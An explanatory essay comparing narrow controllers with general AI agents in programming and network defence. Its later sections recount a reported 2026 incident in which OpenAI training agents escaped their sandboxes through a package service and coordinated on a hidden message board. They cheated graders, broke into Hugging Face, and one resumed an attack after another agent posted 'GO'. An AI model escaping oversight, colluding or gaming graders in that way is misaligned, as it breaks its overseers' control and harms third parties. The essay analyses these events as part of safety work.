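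Companies may not use guaranteed systems if ordinary AI is cheaper and good enough. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that costs will fall once developers can reuse specifications and verification tools. They also accept that a technical solution isn't enough unless people adopt it worldwide. The programme originally aimed to change companies' and governments' incentives by showing that safeguarded AI could capture at least 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI, but general agents spread before the programme could test that.

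## Software work and network defence: tasks with no complete specification

General agents have spread fastest in software, where narrow controllers are least useful. A programmer may have to do almost anything a computer can do, so engineers can't write a short list of permitted actions in advance. Often nobody can say exactly what the finished program should do. In network defence, an opponent also keeps changing tactics, and attacks can move faster than people can respond.

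### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's *time horizon* is the human time at which that chance is 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

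GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 3 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The second figure was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of METR's hardest tasks. METR has since added longer tasks and published the results in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

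Agents do less well on the work that AI companies actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. It also varied a lot with the kind of work, as figures from OpenAI and from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* show:

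| Work at OpenAI | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

A time-horizon curve also shows how reliability falls with length. In its simplest form, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

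where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. OpenAI's two October figures fit a curve with h at about 2.2 hours and b at about 0.66. On that curve, an agent reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

Two points are weak evidence for a curve, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also estimates 16 minutes for OpenAI after correcting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He estimates about nine minutes for Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times too long for OpenAI's real work at that level of reliability.

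Part of the gap comes from the choice of tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that none of the tasks in the original study involved other agents and very few penalized mistakes. METR acknowledges these limits and found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

### Finding out what the program should do

Suppose a pharmacy wants a program that warns staff when a patient has two prescriptions for the same drug. The first version gives false warnings all day, because doctors often prescribe two strengths of one drug so that the patient can adjust the dose. The programmer has to learn which pairs are deliberate, but the pharmacists can't give a complete answer until they have seen a few weeks of false warnings, so they could write a full specification only near the end of the project.

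Lee makes the same point about work in general. It may be unclear at first what needs doing, the goal may change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good. Engineers can't prove much about a program while its goal is unsettled, but a general agent can start with a vague request, build something, and revise it when users complain.

Agents are still much better at solving a stated problem than at working out what the problem is. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely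 hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. The *Vero* tests of verified programming, by contrast, supplied the specifications, and an older OpenAI model met most of them.

So agents cover far more software work than narrow controllers can, but part of their advantage is in the work they do least reliably.

### Whether software work needs autonomy

Most programming fails the test for residual autonomy, because nobody comes to harm if the pharmacy's program takes three weeks, and the programmer can talk to the pharmacists at any time. The programmer could ask a predictor where a bug is likely to be, or which of two designs will probably cause fewer false alarms, and then write the code. This would take longer and cost more than using an agent, so an agent would mainly save labour.

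OpenAI's researchers decide what needs doing and hand bounded pieces of the work to agents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

Saving labour is a strong commercial reason to use agents, and it can create a new need for autonomy. OpenAI (2026) found that by mid-August, agents at the company were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday by a person. Someone has to check that work, because an assignment that looks finished can contain serious mistakes, and people can't read all of it closely while doing their own jobs. Reviewing agents' code may therefore meet the number condition. A predictor suits this task because it could estimate the chance that each change is wrong,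 so that people read the changes most likely to be wrong first.

Monitoring a training run is closer to a real case of residual autonomy, because a run can fail overnight and waste expensive computing until somebody notices. It is also the job that OpenAI's agents do best. A short rule that pauses the run when its error rises sharply would handle many of these failures without an agent.

### Attacks at machine speed

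Network defence passes the test much more clearly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that they took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which is about one every 25 seconds at a steady pace. Most of the actions failed, but an agent loses very little when an attempt fails. Hugging Face observed that agents let an attacker try more routes and replace failed ones faster, and that they leave far more evidence for defenders to interpret.

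Interpreting the evidence from an attack is a task for a predictor. Hugging Face used an open-weight language model, GLM 5.2, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, according to Lex (2026). The company had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender investigating an attack from an attacker.

Acting on the evidence may take only a simple rule. A hospital could disconnect any machine that is probably under an attacker's control. Let p be the predictor's estimate that the machine is compromised, L the loss from leaving a compromised machine connected, and C the cost of disconnecting a healthy one. The rule is to disconnect if:

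pL > (1 − p)C

If L is $500,000 and C is $2,000, the hospital should disconnect the machine whenever p is above about 0.4%. The rule has one action and runs instantly, and engineers could easily verify its code.

However, an attacker who learns about the rule can exploit it. They could make healthy machines look infected so that the hospital disconnects half of its own network, or move slowly enough that p never reaches the threshold. A predictor's past accuracy is therefore worth less here than in the cases of weather and falling grid frequency, where no adversary is studying the controller. Some machines also have no safe default, since disconnecting a device that is keeping a patient alive could be worse than the attack.

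A proof can hold against an opponent who adapts if it covers everything the opponent might do. Cleaveland and colleagues proved that their collision-avoidance strategy works against every manoeuvre an intruder can make within a stated limit. The equivalent for a network is a verified firewall.

### What a verified firewall guarantees

A basic firewall reads the header of each data packet and either lets the packet through or drops it. The header gives the sender's and recipient's addresses, the type of traffic, and numbers that identify the programs at each end. In the older and still common addressing system, these fields take up 104 bits, so about 2 × 10³¹ combinations are possible. That is too many to test one by one, but a firewall's rules sort them into a few groups that a program can check completely.

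Suppose a hospital requires that no packet from the internet ever reaches its scanners. Its firewall applies the first rule that matches:

1. Allow anything from the maintenance company.
2. Drop anything addressed to a scanner.
3. Allow requests to the booking website.
4. Drop everything else.

The checker checks whether any rule that allows packets could let one through to a scanner. Rule 3 is harmless because it applies only to packets for the website. Rule 1 fails because it would let the maintenance company's packets reach a scanner, and an attacker might have broken into that company. Moving rule 2 to the top fixes this, since the firewall then drops every packet addressed to a scanner before it applies any other rule. The maintenance company will soon complain that it can't service the scanners, and someone at the hospital will have to decide whether to allow an exception.

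With the rules in the new order, no attacker can send a packet through the firewall to a scanner. This is guaranteed only if the firewall's code implements the rules correctly and all outside traffic passes through the firewall.

However, the firewall has to let booking requests through, and one of them might exploit a flaw in the website's software. An attacker who takes over the website could then reach the scanners from inside the hospital, without crossing the firewall again. A stolen password causes a similar problem, because the attacker's login looks like an ordinary one.

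Both weaknesses mattered in July. The agents used Hugging Face passwords and keys that people had accidentally made public, and exploited flaws in how the company's servers processed files. A firewall can't block all files from strangers when the service exists to accept them.

OpenAI's own network had a different gap. Its *sandboxes*, the isolated virtual computers in which the agents worked, were supposed to have no internet access, but they could reach a service that downloaded software packages from the internet. The agents got that service to pass on their requests. A proof that no sandbox connects directly to the internet could have been valid without ruling out this indirect route.

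A better specification would cover chains of connections. Engineers could draw each machine as a point and each permitted connection as an arrow, then have a program search for any path from a sandbox to the internet. The program would immediately find the path through the package service. The engineers would have to remove that connection or show that the service passes on only legitimate downloads. The second option requires verifying the behaviour of a large program, which is much harder than verifying a list of firewall rules.

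### Agents that find and patch flaws

Since a firewall can't block attacks that look like ordinary traffic, defenders also have to fix the software behind it. DARPA, which ran the HACMS programme, tested how well AI could do this in its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that used language models to find and repair flaws in real C and Java programs. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, describes these systems as fully autonomous.

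In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. DARPA gives these results as 86% found and 68% patched, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. These percentages match a total of 63 planted flaws, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70, which lowers them to 77% and 61%. The systems patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found.

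A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. The teams spent $359,000 in the final, less than a quarter of it on language models and the rest on other computing.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They produced patches for 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the six in C, CyberScoop reported. DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million in bonuses for finding and fixing flaws in important software, and by March 2026 the teams had found 83 more, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

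Patching is easier to automate than most programming because a patch has a partial specification. The input that triggered the flaw must no longer do so, and the program must still pass its tests. But both checks rely on examples, so a patch can pass them and still leave another way to trigger the same flaw. The new programming language in HACMS ruled out a whole class of flaws at once, but the researchers had to rewrite much of the quadcopter's software to use it. Patching agents are more useful for the large amount of old software that nobody will rewrite.

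Agents that write software patches won't necessarily make hospitals safer quickly. Health care takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Once a patch is written, the hospital still has to test it, find a time when the equipment is free, and install it. Airlines had the same trouble with TCAS, their collision-avoidance system. If the whole process takes months, an engineer has time to spend an hour reviewing the patch, so the agent that writes it doesn't need to act alone. That changes if attackers are already using the flaw.

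### One general model or many services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued that a collection of AI services, each limited to a narrow task, could do everything a single general agent could, as long as one of them developed new services. That service would build a tool for any job that lacked one. No system in the collection would need long-term goals of its own.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that powerful services would be hard to make safe, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent. A service with the task "keep this hospital's network secure" would need access to every machine and would have to make plans that run for months, so it would have most of the dangers of a general agent. If the hospital instead used 500 small services, each scoring one kind of log entry, something would have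 to combine their results and choose a response during an attack.

The AI Cyber Challenge suggests that useful services exist between those extremes. Finding and fixing flaws takes a lot of skill, but a system can do it on a copy of the code, without access to the hospital. Responding to an attack in progress supports Ngo's position better, because the defender needs both broad knowledge and control of many machines.

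Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, argued in 2023 that *foundation models*, large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, had changed the economics. Drexler's report predates the success of these models. Suppose that training a general model costs $1 billion and adapting it to a task costs $10,000, while training a specialist from scratch costs $5 million. The general model is cheaper for anyone who needs more than about 200 tasks. Companies will therefore build the general model first, even if they only want to sell narrow services. The finalists in DARPA's challenge built their systems around general language models, and robot makers increasingly adapt generalist models to single jobs.

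Drexler revised his account for language models in the same year. He maintained that broad knowledge doesn't turn a model into a single agent with a single purpose. A company can run many copies of one model, each with its own limited task, and have some copies check proposals from others. This is a good reply to the economic argument, since training one model for everything doesn't require giving any copy control of everything. But it relies on the copies staying separate and within their tasks, and OpenAI's agents didn't stay separate or within their tasks.

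### How OpenAI's agents got out

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models with rewards for completing tasks. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, starting on 12 May, some of them left messages as files in the shared package service, and other agents found and answered them. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity later that month, but the people who handled an outage in the package service in July didn't know the activity's significance. They rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed testing the models' hacking skills, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

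The 898 test tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents looked for answers elsewhere, which led them to Hugging Face. They shared passwords and discoveries, and divided up the work. From 13 July they also broke further into OpenAI's own systems. A security alert exposed them on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

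The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answer to their task by cheating, but they had read online that the grading program also checked the method, which OpenAI's version didn't do. The grader took the place of a specification, and the agents spent days breaking into another company's servers to meet a requirement that wasn't in it.

Some agents wrote that the activity was unethical and left, and one rejected a plan to email the owner of a dataset. Another stopped because it had no authorisation to attack Hugging Face, then resumed when a different agent posted "GO". Bengio and colleagues had warned that agents might cooperate at people's expense without anyone programming them to, and these agents did so even though they had separate tasks. Drexler has argued that developers can make such collusion less likely by using differently trained systems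 and limiting communication between them. But Barnett's economic argument implies that developers have a financial reason not to vary the training, because the cheapest set of services is many copies of one model.

OpenAI points out that the models had fewer safeguards than its products do. In later tests, using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions made the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so it may do less well on a different one.

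In training, OpenAI is also making wider use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken or impossible task and stopping safely. It is building exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which might have stopped the agent that obeyed "GO".

Failures of narrow controllers have so far had worse consequences than failures of general agents. TCAS failed to prevent 71 deaths at Überlingen, while OpenAI reports that the July incident didn't affect its customers' data or its services. But TCAS could do no more than give a wrong order to climb or descend, whereas the agents' failure spread through two companies' systems because they could write code, search for passwords and recruit other agents.

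Part of OpenAI's response is to put simpler controls around the agents. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown, a task that would suit a narrow controller.

### A general system that writes the tool and leaves

Much software work already allows a compromise, because it produces a narrow tool. The pharmacy may need a general agent, or a programmer with a predictor, to write its warning program. Once the pharmacists are happy with the program, it can run for years without the agent or the programmer. The same approach worked for ASPIRE's robot programs, and Safeguarded AI relies on it to design controllers.

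For the general system to leave, its access has to end too. OpenAI's agents left messages and passwords where later agents could find them, so closing one agent's session didn't end its influence. It would be safer to give the agent a fresh computer and a copy of the code, let only the finished program out, and erase everything else. People could then inspect the program and formally verify whatever properties they can specify. They would still have to look for harmful behaviour that the specification doesn't cover, which is easier in a 200-line filter than in a large application.

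This also works for some network defence. When someone finds a flaw in the hospital's booking website, an agent could write a filter to block requests that exploit it, and a checker could confirm that the filter still accepts every properly formed booking. The filter would act on each request far faster than any general model could.

If an attacker adapts, the hospital may need the agent repeatedly. Suppose the attacker finds a new way into the website every six hours, and the hospital notices at once. If the agent takes 45 minutes to write each filter and a person takes an hour to approve it, the website is vulnerable for 1.75 hours out of every six, or 29% of the time. Without human review, that falls to 12.5%, so the hospital has a strong reason to drop it. If the attacker finds a new way in every 45 minutes or less, the website is always vulnerable, even without human review.

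A simple automatic rule could take the website offline until each filter is ready. Patients can book by phone for an hour or two, so the hospital could keep its human reviewer. It couldn't take its patient records offline, because doctors need them at all hours.
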